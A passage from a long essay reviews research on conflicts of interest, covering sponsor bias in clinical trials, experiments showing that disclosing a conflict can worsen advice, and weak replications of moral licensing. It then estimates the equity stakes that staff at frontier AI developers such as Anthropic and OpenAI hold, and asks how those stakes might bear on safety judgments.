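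A drug may look better in its maker's trials because companies back better drugs or test them against weaker rivals. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) ruled out both explanations by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three that others funded. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

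Most of that difference arose because trials with results favourable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, much of it disappeared. The difference was also smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly before starting them. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen patients, doses or trial lengths that favoured their drugs, although they might have done so in ways she could not measure.

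So the published record could favour the company even if every scientist in a sponsored trial judged it honestly. Someone may have cynically withheld the disappointing trials. Or a manager may have sincerely thought that a trial with a bad result must have gone wrong, and never asked whether a trial with a good result had gone wrong too, much as the students in Ditto and Lopez's study retested bad news more often than good. The published figures look the same in both cases.

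More recent evidence is mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and about 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison does not hold the drugs constant, so those in trials that companies funded alone may have been more promising. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that in hand surgery, 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones had a positive main result, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?*, which examined studies that combine many trials to rank treatments, found that company-funded authors drew more favourable conclusions but did not find significantly larger effects. The Cochrane review likewise found that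 conclusions favoured sponsors more than the numerical results did.

Outright concealment also plays a part. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 papers on how biomedical research handles such conflicts. When researchers checked authors' declarations against public payment records, the typical study found that only 37% matched completely, and results ranged from 1% to 94%. One study looked at doctors who had received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices and later published in that field. It found that 15% consistently named the company. Payments that large are unlikely to have been forgotten. But the review also found that many people who have to declare or assess conflicts are unsure what counts, so some omissions may be honest mistakes. Most of the research it found concerns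 disclosure rules, so it provides little evidence about what else might work.

### Separating bias from selection and dishonesty

Nearly all of this evidence has three possible explanations: the professional's judgment was sincerely biased, companies chose professionals who already agreed with them, or the professional knew better and went along anyway. The studies differ in which of these they can rule out.

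| Study | Who made the judgments | Can it exclude selection? | Can it exclude knowing dishonesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, accounting cases | Working auditors | Yes, the researchers assigned the client | No |
| Moore and colleagues, company valuation | Members of the public | Yes, the researchers assigned the side | Largely, since valuations were private and accuracy paid |
| Sah and Loewenstein | Trainee doctors | Yes, the researchers assigned the questions | Partly, since answers were confidential |
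| Carey and colleagues | Practising doctors | Largely, by comparing each doctor before and after | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Practising doctors | Partly | No |
| Oostrom | Drug companies and trial researchers | Largely, by comparing the same drugs | No |

None of these studies pays working professionals for accurate private judgments. The best evidence of sincere bias comes from people with no training in valuing companies, and the best evidence about trained people cannot show whether they believed what they said. A professional with strong standards might keep an accurate private opinion and still give the client the benefit of the doubt. Her conduct would be compromised, and her clients and patients would be no better off than if her opinion were biased too.

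## Does disclosing a conflict of interest make advice more honest?

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest like those of auditors, doctors and analysts is to disclose them to the people who rely on their judgment. American companies have to report what they pay their auditors for work other than auditing, and a 2010 law requires publication of industry gifts to doctors worth as little as about $10. Sah (2023) observes in *The paradox of disclosure* that advisers like such policies because they can carry on as before, and may feel absolved if their advice turns out badly.

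In his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the management scholar Daylian Cain sets out what disclosure needs in order to work. The people receiving the advice must be able to estimate whether, and how much, the conflict has influenced the adviser, and then correct for that influence. Disclosure must also not cause harm that they fail to correct.

A patient who hears that her doctor takes fees from a drug company can't easily estimate how much the fees influence his advice, because she would have to know how tempting they are and how scrupulous he is. Cain argues that most people also picture a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they overlook bias that the doctor himself doesn't notice and expect too little distortion in his advice.

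Correcting for biased advice is hard because people struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, and accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. Each student first saw a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low, so for the US population, where the true figure was 281 million, the suggestions were 422 million and 141 million. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction, and others were told it was random. The students' answers moved towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

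Disclosure could also make the advice itself worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say (strategic exaggeration), which Cain compares to yelling louder at people who have covered their ears. They may also feel freer to mislead because they think listeners have had fair warning (moral licensing).

### The coin jars

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students and six jars of coins. Each student was either an adviser or a listener throughout. Advisers could examine a jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Listeners did not know this range and saw the jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away, as the experimenter carried it across the room. Each listener received an adviser's written suggestion before guessing the jar's value.

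Listeners earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were more than $5 off. Some advisers were on the same pay scale, and the form disclosed this. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the listener's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Half of the conflicted groups used a form that did not mention this, and the other half used one that explained it in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate of each jar's value, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The researchers picked one of the six rounds at random and paid everyone based on that round.

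The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives averages per jar.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
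| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately thought the jar was worth, and those who had to disclose the conflict suggested $7.10 more. Listeners seemed warier after disclosure, as the average gap between the suggestion and their guess grew from $5.17 to $7.64, although chance could explain that increase. But the suggestions rose by $4, more than the gap did, so the guesses rose too. With disclosure, listeners earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

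A flaw in the task complicates this result. People undervalue jars of coins, and even advisers with no reason to exaggerate guessed more than $2 too low for the average jar. Inflated advice could therefore bring a listener closer to the truth, and when the conflict was disclosed, listeners' average guess was within two cents of the correct average. They still earned less because their individual guesses missed by more, some too high and some too low. Cain recalculated the earnings as if each jar had held what the unconflicted advisers thought it held. Listeners then earned $1.89 with a hidden conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one, a statistically significant difference.

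Most of the exaggeration also seems to have been deliberate. Advisers who suggested $24.16 privately believed $16.95, so the result is better evidence about knowingly misleading advice than about sincere bias. Cain wonders whether some conflicted advisers had begun to believe their own advice, since their private estimates were more than a dollar higher than the other advisers', but that difference could easily be due to chance.

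Experience did not help the listeners. The researchers announced the true value of each jar in the last three rounds, and listeners earned no more in those rounds than in the first three.

### The house prices

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) used houses instead of coins. In the version that Cain's dissertation describes, 261 people took part, and the listeners guessed the sale prices of four houses near the university in Pittsburgh. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and a list of features, but only the advisers saw the official tax valuation and the prices of similar houses nearby. Each listener kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers with a conflict to disclose had to copy out the disclosure by hand.

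The houses sold for $190,400 on average. A fourth group, whose advisers disclosed that they earned more for accurate guesses, did not differ significantly from the group in the first column.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $203,000 | $203,200 | $203,900 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,300 | $236,100 | $255,400 |
| Amount the listener took off | $600 | $11,200 | $25,600 |
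| Listener's guess | $202,500 | $221,200 | $229,600 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

People did not undervalue the houses as they had the coins, so discounting the conflicted advice generally moved listeners closer to the true value. Listeners who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more than twice as much as those who did not, but they still earned over a third less, a statistically significant difference. Their average guess and the advisers' earnings also rose, but both increases could be due to chance.

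An invented example, with figures close to these averages, shows how a warned listener can lose. Suppose a house sold for $200,000, and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $230,000. The listener subtracts $10,000 out of ordinary caution and guesses $220,000, which is $20,000 too high. On the experiment's pay scale, she earns $1.50 and the adviser earns $1.60.

Now suppose the adviser has to disclose the conflict and suggests $250,000. The listener takes the warning seriously and subtracts $25,000. Her guess of $225,000 is $25,000 too high, so she earns 50 cents while the adviser earns $2. Disclosure increased the adviser's exaggeration by $20,000 but the listener's discount by only $15,000, so her error grew by $5,000. The warning would have helped her only if she had subtracted more than $30,000, which she could not have known because she never sees the adviser's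 private estimate.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) includes two smaller studies of why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected listeners to dismiss obviously inflated advice. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead a listener deliberately if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict.

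Strategic exaggeration also has a logical problem as an explanation, which Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge. If exaggerating more would earn an adviser more, a purely selfish adviser should already have done it before disclosure. Advisers must have been holding back for some other reason, and concern for the listener is an obvious candidate. That favours moral licensing, but the study of moral licensing measured only what people called acceptable, so it does not show that a change of attitude caused the inflated advice.

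*Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, a paper from the Dutch pension research network Netspar, reports an experiment in which disclosure did not make advisers find deception more acceptable. Advisers also did not expect listeners to react drastically to disclosure, and they gave deceptive advice as often with it as without it.

### Does good behaviour license bad behaviour?

The idea of moral licensing comes from a wider theory that a good deed earns people a kind of credit, which they later use on a bad one. In 2001 the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Later experimenters reported that people who had bought environmentally friendly products shared less money and stole more.

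*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), by Blanken and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate. A second meta-analysis two years later found 0.32. But the effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

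Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, checked the data behind both meta-analyses. The larger dataset recorded one effect of about 0.5 as 3.2 and 3.5 because the original paper had mislabelled a statistic. After corrections, the average effect was 0.27. Kuper and Bott then re-estimated it using two methods that account for missing studies.

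Publication bias makes small, imprecise studies show larger effects than big ones. One method therefore fits a line through the results to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find, which was −0.05, or essentially zero. The other method estimates how likely studies without significant results are to be published and adjusts for this, which gave an effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the true effect could lie between the two.

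Direct replications have had similar results. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three studies, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, that failed to reproduce a finding that people who write about their own good traits then give less to charity. A larger project, with 3,134 participants, did reproduce Monin and Miller's effect, but the effect size was only 0.15.

*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of licensing so far. Its co-authors include Don Moore from the coin-jar study. Doctoral students in a seminar he taught with Leif Nelson repeated a random sample of published licensing studies, with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings and 8% of the repetitions. Another 20% of the repetitions showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good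 behaviour, and 72% showed no clear effect. The students could repeat only studies that work online, and some of the materials may be out of date.

Moral licensing may depend on having an audience, which disclosure always has. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, pooled 115 experiments and found an average effect of 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. After allowing for publication bias, they still found moderate evidence of licensing among people who were observed.

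The theory of moral credit is therefore weak support for the coin-jar result, but the result can be explained without it. A seller who writes "sold as seen" on an old car has not done a good deed, but he may still feel that he owes the buyer less, since the buyer now knows to check the engine. An adviser who discloses a conflict may reason the same way. *Preventing Disclosure-Induced Moral Licensing* (2023) also reports some evidence, from an experiment with practising company directors, that greater transparency can license more biased decisions.

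### When disclosure improves advice

Sah has since repeated the house-price experiment, and the advisers with a conflict of interest again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose it. She found little or no sign that disclosure changed the listeners' guesses, but across the original study and the repetition combined, listeners earned less when advisers had to disclose their conflict.

In other settings, disclosure has made advice better. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure reminds advisers how people in their position are supposed to behave. Among members of the public playing advisers, disclosure tended to increase bias in those playing financial advisers, a role they assumed was self-interested, and to reduce it in those playing medical advisers, a role they assumed put patients first. Disclosure typically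 reduced bias among real financial and medical professionals, who are often trained to put the client first.

Disclosure can also help by changing who has a conflict. In the coin and house studies, advisers could not refuse the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have one. Each adviser knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in and advised a listener who could see only a small corner of it. The adviser chose to be paid either $5 if the listener's guess was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

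Without disclosure, 63% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose their choice. Extremely biased advice, at least 100 dots too high, fell from 27% of cases to 8%, and the share of listeners who guessed accurately rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was required, and 23% when advisers could decide for themselves whether to disclose.

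Among advisers who chose the conflict, advice was no more biased with disclosure than without it, but with only 17 and 31 people in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a real difference. In an earlier experiment with the same task and an unavoidable conflict, disclosure roughly tripled the average exaggeration, from 29 dots to 92. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that when a conflict is forced on people, disclosing it makes them feel licensed to give biased advice, because they can tell themselves they have been honest about something they could not help. That excuse is weaker for people who chose the conflict.

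For this to work, advisers must know about the duty to disclose when they accept the conflict. But as Sah points out in a review, disclosure often comes long afterwards.

Advisers may also behave better if they have a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had listeners rate their advisers from one to five stars and use earlier ratings to pick an adviser for the next round. An adviser earned 75 cents each time a listener picked her and another 50 cents if that listener chose a particular jar of coins. Advisers valued a jar about the same with or without the bonus when listeners did not know about it, but valued the bonus jar about 52 cents higher when listeners did know.

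Reputation, then, had kept the advice honest, and disclosure undid that effect. But advisers gained more from being picked than from the bonus, which is not true of every conflict of interest. Deck and Tracy also told listeners roughly what the jar they had turned down was worth, whereas patients and investors seldom learn how the alternative would have worked out.

### How realistic are the tests?

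In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) respond to studies that favour disclosure by arguing that it works well in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious when an adviser is lying.

Two studies combined disclosure with another check on advisers. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt told advisers the true value of an item to within a narrow range, and many advisers suggested figures outside it. The listeners later learned the value, so they could often tell that the adviser had lied. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang let listeners ask for a penalty for bad advice, and a dishonest adviser was always penalized if the listener asked. Outside a laboratory, a bad recommendation may come from dishonesty, bias or bad luck, and the person who followed it usually can't tell which.

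Cain and Banker make a similar complaint about Sah's 2019 experiments. They argue that in some of them the medical advisers knew which option was better for the patient, so recommending the other was plainly a lie, while the financial advisers could claim to have meant well. The two groups might therefore have differed because of how deniable the lie was, and not because of medical norms. Where Sah removed this difference in deniability, Cain and Banker accept that disclosure reduced lying among people thinking in medical terms, but deny that this shows anything about unintentional bias.

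Their criticism partly applies to Cain's own work, as they admit. The advisers in the house study privately valued the average house at about $204,000 but suggested $255,000. They could deny having lied, since nobody else saw the private figure, but they were not sincerely mistaken. So neither side has tested the case that most worries Cain and Banker, a doctor who honestly asks what is best for her patient and concludes that it is also what pays her. Disclosure might make such a doctor reexamine her reasons, or it might do nothing, because as far as she can tell she isn't exaggerating.

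### Pressure on the listener

Even a listener who distrusts the advice may follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain offered members of the public a choice between two lotteries, each decided by a die roll. In a trial run without advisers, 98% had preferred the first lottery, which had better prizes. Advisers with a conflict won a prize of their own only if the listener picked the second. Among listeners advised to pick the second lottery, 53% did so when they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did so when the adviser had disclosed it. Listeners who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down.

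Sah's 2023 review describes two kinds of discomfort people can feel about refusing advice after an adviser discloses a commission. Refusing denies the adviser the money, so a disclosure meant as a warning can come across as a request. It also implies that the adviser is corrupt, which most people are reluctant to suggest to someone's face. On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a researcher offered passengers either $5 for filling in a survey or a lottery ticket that was worth less on average. Only 8% took the ticket when he made no recommendation, 20% did when he recommended it, and 42% did when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it.

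These pressures weaken when the adviser isn't there. In further lottery experiments, the share of listeners who followed the bad advice fell from 84% to 52% when a third party disclosed the conflict, and from 88% to 50% when listeners could change their minds after the adviser had left.

Disclosure can increase trust. Sah describes recorded consultations between surgeons and more than 250 men with early prostate cancer, for whom surgery and radiation offer similar prospects. Some surgeons admitted to a bias towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. The surgeons who admitted a bias may have differed in other ways, so Sah and her colleagues showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon, either with or without the admission. Surgery was chosen by 74% of the men who heard the admission and 65% of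 those who didn't. The men seem to have taken the admission as a sign of expertise.

The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, tried a more careful form of disclosure. It wrote to patients before their appointments if their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. In an experiment with about 1,900 patients, 57% of those sent the letter knew about the relationship afterwards. Patients sent the letter trusted their doctors as much as those who weren't, and they were no more likely to miss appointments. The letter informed people without putting pressure on them, but few used what they learned. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

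In the last study of the 2011 paper, listeners put less weight on conflicted advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this happened only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each was accurately labeled, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

### Telling others and admitting it to oneself

In all these experiments, someone else learns of an adviser's conflict of interest. A person judging her own career can tell other people about her stake in it, but she can also simply admit it to herself. None of the experiments tested the effect of that private admission, so any conclusion about it drawn from them is an inference.

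Some of the harm from disclosure probably would not carry over to judging one's own choices. Strategic exaggeration requires a listener who is expected to discount the advice, and pressure to comply also requires a listener. Disclosure also hardly changed the advisers' private estimates, which averaged $203,200 for the houses when the conflict was hidden and $203,900 when it was disclosed. The estimates for the coins were also close. Disclosure changed advisers' advice far more than their beliefs, but they were offered a bonus for accurate beliefs, an incentive few people have when they think about their careers.

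Moral licensing could also affect someone who admits a bias only to herself. If she acknowledges that owning shares in a company biases her, she may feel she has dealt with the problem and check her reasons less carefully. Rotella and colleagues' results make this less likely, because the licensing effect was weak when nobody was watching. In the closest direct evidence, warning bargainers about self-serving bias neither reduced nor increased it.

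The experiments apply more directly to AI staff who state their shareholdings publicly, because these staff are disclosing to others. One relevant finding is that listeners may take an admission of bias as a sign of expertise. But most of the advisers in these studies knew their figures were too high, whereas an employee who publishes an argument for her company's work usually believes it.

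## How much money do staff at frontier AI developers have at stake?

Staff at frontier AI developers can gain or lose millions of dollars, whereas advisers in the disclosure experiments could gain a few dollars by misleading someone. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost of Anthropic's staff at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. The average employee's shares are worth many times that.

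### How equity pay works

Employees usually receive and sell their shares in stages:

1. The company makes a grant. This may be a stock option, which is a right to buy a share later at today's price, or a restricted stock unit (RSU), which is a promise of a share at no cost.
2. The grant vests, often over four years, so someone who leaves early gets only part of it.
3. While the company is private, it may run a share sale, called a tender offer, in which staff sell some of their vested shares to investors or back to the company.
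4. The company may list on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy its shares.
5. A lock-up then stops staff from selling most of their shares for some months, so that a flood of sales does not push the price down.

An employee's wealth depends on the company's decisions from the day she is granted shares until the day she sells them. Unvested shares give her a reason to stay, and she has a reason to want the price to rise for as long as she holds shares, even after she resigns. A former employee who criticises the company while still holding its shares is arguing against her own financial interest.

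After the lock-up ends, keeping shares is mostly a choice. But listed companies usually let staff sell only in certain periods, often just after financial results, because staff may know things that investors do not. According to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, Anthropic considered requiring ordinary employees to sell through plans set up in advance. An employee with such a plan no longer chooses when to sell, but she still gains or loses with the share price until each sale goes through.

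### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, values the company at $1.5 trillion and estimates that its 5,300 employees held $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. Other reports valued the company at about $1.1 trillion at a similar share price. The difference seems to arise because the higher valuation includes shares not yet issued, such as those staff will receive when they exercise their options.

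The seven cofounders hold about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together, but the $232 billion includes very little of that. If it included all of it, the average for everyone else would be only about $17.5 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) traces the $232 billion to the prospectus, the document a company publishes for investors before listing. Two lines there show 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under RSUs. The cofounders own nearly all their shares outright. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each had about 240 million shares, of which only about 2.8 million were options or RSUs close to vesting. Removing those lowers the average by about $300,000. The cofounders may have other awards that vest later, but these would have to be enormous to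 bring the average near $17.5 million.

The $44 million figure is still a poor estimate of what an employee could keep. It does not subtract tax or the $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. It also includes $85 billion of RSUs, an average of $16 million per employee, that had not vested on the day of the listing. Staff lose these if they leave before they vest. But the figure leaves out any shares that staff already owned.

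The sale rules give a rough idea of how much is missing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 10% of the group's holdings on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts this 10% at 315 million shares. The group therefore held about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at $83 each. Because the group includes people who have left, dividing that sum by 5,300 would overstate the average holding of current staff.

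### Who holds the most

Employees' holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites estimates by the investment firm Hill that nearly every employee became a millionaire and that up to 2,800, about half the staff, held more than $10 million. A typical employee therefore had around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, reports that Hill counted 598 employees with at least $100 million, excluding the founders. Together, those 598 people, about 11% of the staff, would have at least about $60 billion, while the 2,500 or so employees with less than $10 million would have at most $25 billion.

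These are estimates, because the prospectus does not show how the awards are spread among staff. CNBC counted at least 400 people above $100 million, fewer than Hill did. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gives $10 million to $35 million for people hired in the past two years and over $100 million for most of those hired earlier. That would put almost everybody above $10 million, which conflicts with Hill. The estimates all show that the date of hiring matters a great deal. Staff who joined early got their options when the shares were cheap, and employees can use their options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91.

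After the first-day sales, non-founder staff can sell another 35% of their vested shares once Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could have sold $1 million on the first day and could sell $3.5 million early in 2027. The other $5.5 million unlocks in stages after later financial results. The cofounders were able to sell in the offering itself, and each sold 1.4% of their shares, worth about $280 million.

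Anthropic's shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 three trading days later, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Technology shares were falling generally that week. An employee whose shares were worth $10 million at the first trade would have lost about $2.65 million by the close that Tuesday.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

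Anthropic's figures do not represent the whole industry. OpenAI staff have sold shares mainly through tender offers. According to the Chinese technology outlet 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others sold an average of $8.3 million. Only employees who had held their shares for two years could sell.

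In August 2026 OpenAI bought back roughly another $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, this time at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). These figures cover the shares that staff have sold. The shares they still hold may be worth much more, but their value depends on a listing that OpenAI has applied for confidentially.

Anthropic also ran a tender offer before it listed. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, estimated that staff of the two companies had cashed out about $14 billion by June 2026. But Anthropic's employees sold less than investors wanted to buy, choosing to keep a larger stake than they had to. 金融界 suggests that some expected a better price after the listing.

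Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, so its staff can sell their vested shares without waiting for an IPO. There is no public tally of their holdings like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. The value of their shares also depends on search advertising and cloud computing, so any one decision about an AI model matters less to their wealth. Google is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, so DeepMind employees with Alphabet shares gain a little when that competitor does well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, values Google's and Amazon's combined stakes in Anthropic at $316 billion.

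Meta is also publicly traded and earns most of its money from advertising. 36氪 reports that since 2024 Meta and others have offered AI researchers pay packages of $100 million or more. Those offers went to a few people whom companies were competing to hire, so they are weak evidence of what most of Meta's AI staff hold.

xAI is part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion. Its staff hold shares in a company that also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Reuters reports that a staggered lock-up will release another 12.9 billion SpaceX shares by mid-2027, though most of these presumably belong to other people.

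### What a costly decision would cost each person

Suppose a safety evaluator at a publicly traded AI developer holds $10 million of its shares. Her job is to test models for dangerous abilities before release. She has found something worrying in a model, and she thinks that delaying its release would cut the share price by 30%. If she is right, a delay would cost her $3 million.

She could lose more if she holds options. When the share price is $83, an option to buy at $2.91 is worth $80.09, and a 30% fall in the share price reduces that by 31%. But a recent hire's option to buy at $50 would fall from $33 to $8.10, a loss of 75%, so $10 million in such options would shrink by about $7.5 million.

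Arguing for a delay costs an employee roughly what she would lose if the company delayed, multiplied by how much her argument raises the chance of a delay. The holdings below are loosely based on the Anthropic estimates, and the figures for influence are invented.

| | Junior employee | Safety evaluator | Early-hired executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsold shares | $2 million | $10 million | $200 million |
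| Loss if the price falls 30% | $600,000 | $3 million | $60 million |
| How much her argument raises the chance of a delay | 0.01 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| Expected cost of making the argument | $60 | $150,000 | $12 million |

The junior employee has almost no financial reason to keep quiet to protect the share price. She may have a better reason to keep her manager happy, since she would lose $1 million if she were fired with half her shares unvested. The share price matters far more to the executive than the job does. The evaluator is in much the same position as the auditors Moore and colleagues studied, with a duty to judge impartially and an employer that would prefer one answer.

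Larger sums are not always harder to give up. A cofounder with $20 billion would lose $6 billion but still have $14 billion, plus the money from shares already sold, while the junior employee's $600,000 could be the price of a home. All seven cofounders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding.

The 30% is an assumption and may be far too high for a single delay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed its frontier training by more than a month. The shares still opened 34% above the offer price. Nobody knows how high they would have opened without the delay, but the disclosure plainly did not deter buyers.

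Releasing a dangerous model could also lower the share price. If a scandal would halve it, money alone would favour delay only when the evaluator thought a scandal more than 60% likely, since a 60% chance of a 50% loss is an expected loss of 30%. Below that, she has a financial incentive to release. The calculation leaves out harm to people who own no shares, except where that harm leads to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

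Formal power at Anthropic does not simply depend on how much stock people own. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the cofounders has 50.1% of shareholder votes on general matters, but a separate trust elects most of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Employees receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on certain limited matters. An evaluator's influence therefore comes mostly from what she writes in her report and whether the people above her act on it.

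### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

OpenAI staff who left could once lose equity they had already earned. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to say that it existed.

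The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly with very advanced AI. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and The New York Times valued it at roughly $1.7 million.

Within days of the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, unless the promise was mutual. In June, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to protect staff who warn about risks. According to the labour-law blog OnLabor, nine current and former OpenAI employees were behind the letter.

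If Altman was right, nobody lost vested equity, but the threat of losing it could still keep people quiet. Because the agreements were secret, an outsider who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they were satisfied or had signed an agreement not to criticise it.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it does not make his judgment of OpenAI correct. He expected to lose the money when he refused, so he accepted a result that hurt him, like the students who lost Batson's coin toss and gave away the good task.

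OpenAI's August 2026 buyback was open to both current and former staff. A private company decides who may sell in its tender offers, and vested shares are of little use to someone who can never sell them. A public listing weakens this control because former employees can sell on the open market once the lock-up ends. Employees at a listed company still forfeit their unvested shares if they leave.

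### Stakes other than money

Selling shares can make it easier for staff to leave. 36氪 notes that founders have traditionally resisted large share sales before a listing, because staff who are already rich have less reason to keep working so hard. An employee who has sold $8 million of shares can afford to resign on principle, though she might still stay for other reasons.

The work itself gives staff a stake in their employers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their staff can use systems that nobody outside has seen. Having worked at one of them also impresses other employers and investors. Fore reports, in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026), that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question may put off some people who care mainly about money, but candidates can easily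 give the answer the company wants even if it is not true. A candidate who does not care about the shares may still care a great deal about being where the important work happens.

The risk of losing friends can give an employee a reason to stay at a company or to leave it, depending on whether those friends are mostly colleagues or mostly critics of the company. Anthropic drew many of its early staff and supporters from people worried about AI risk, including effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the effective altruism movement.

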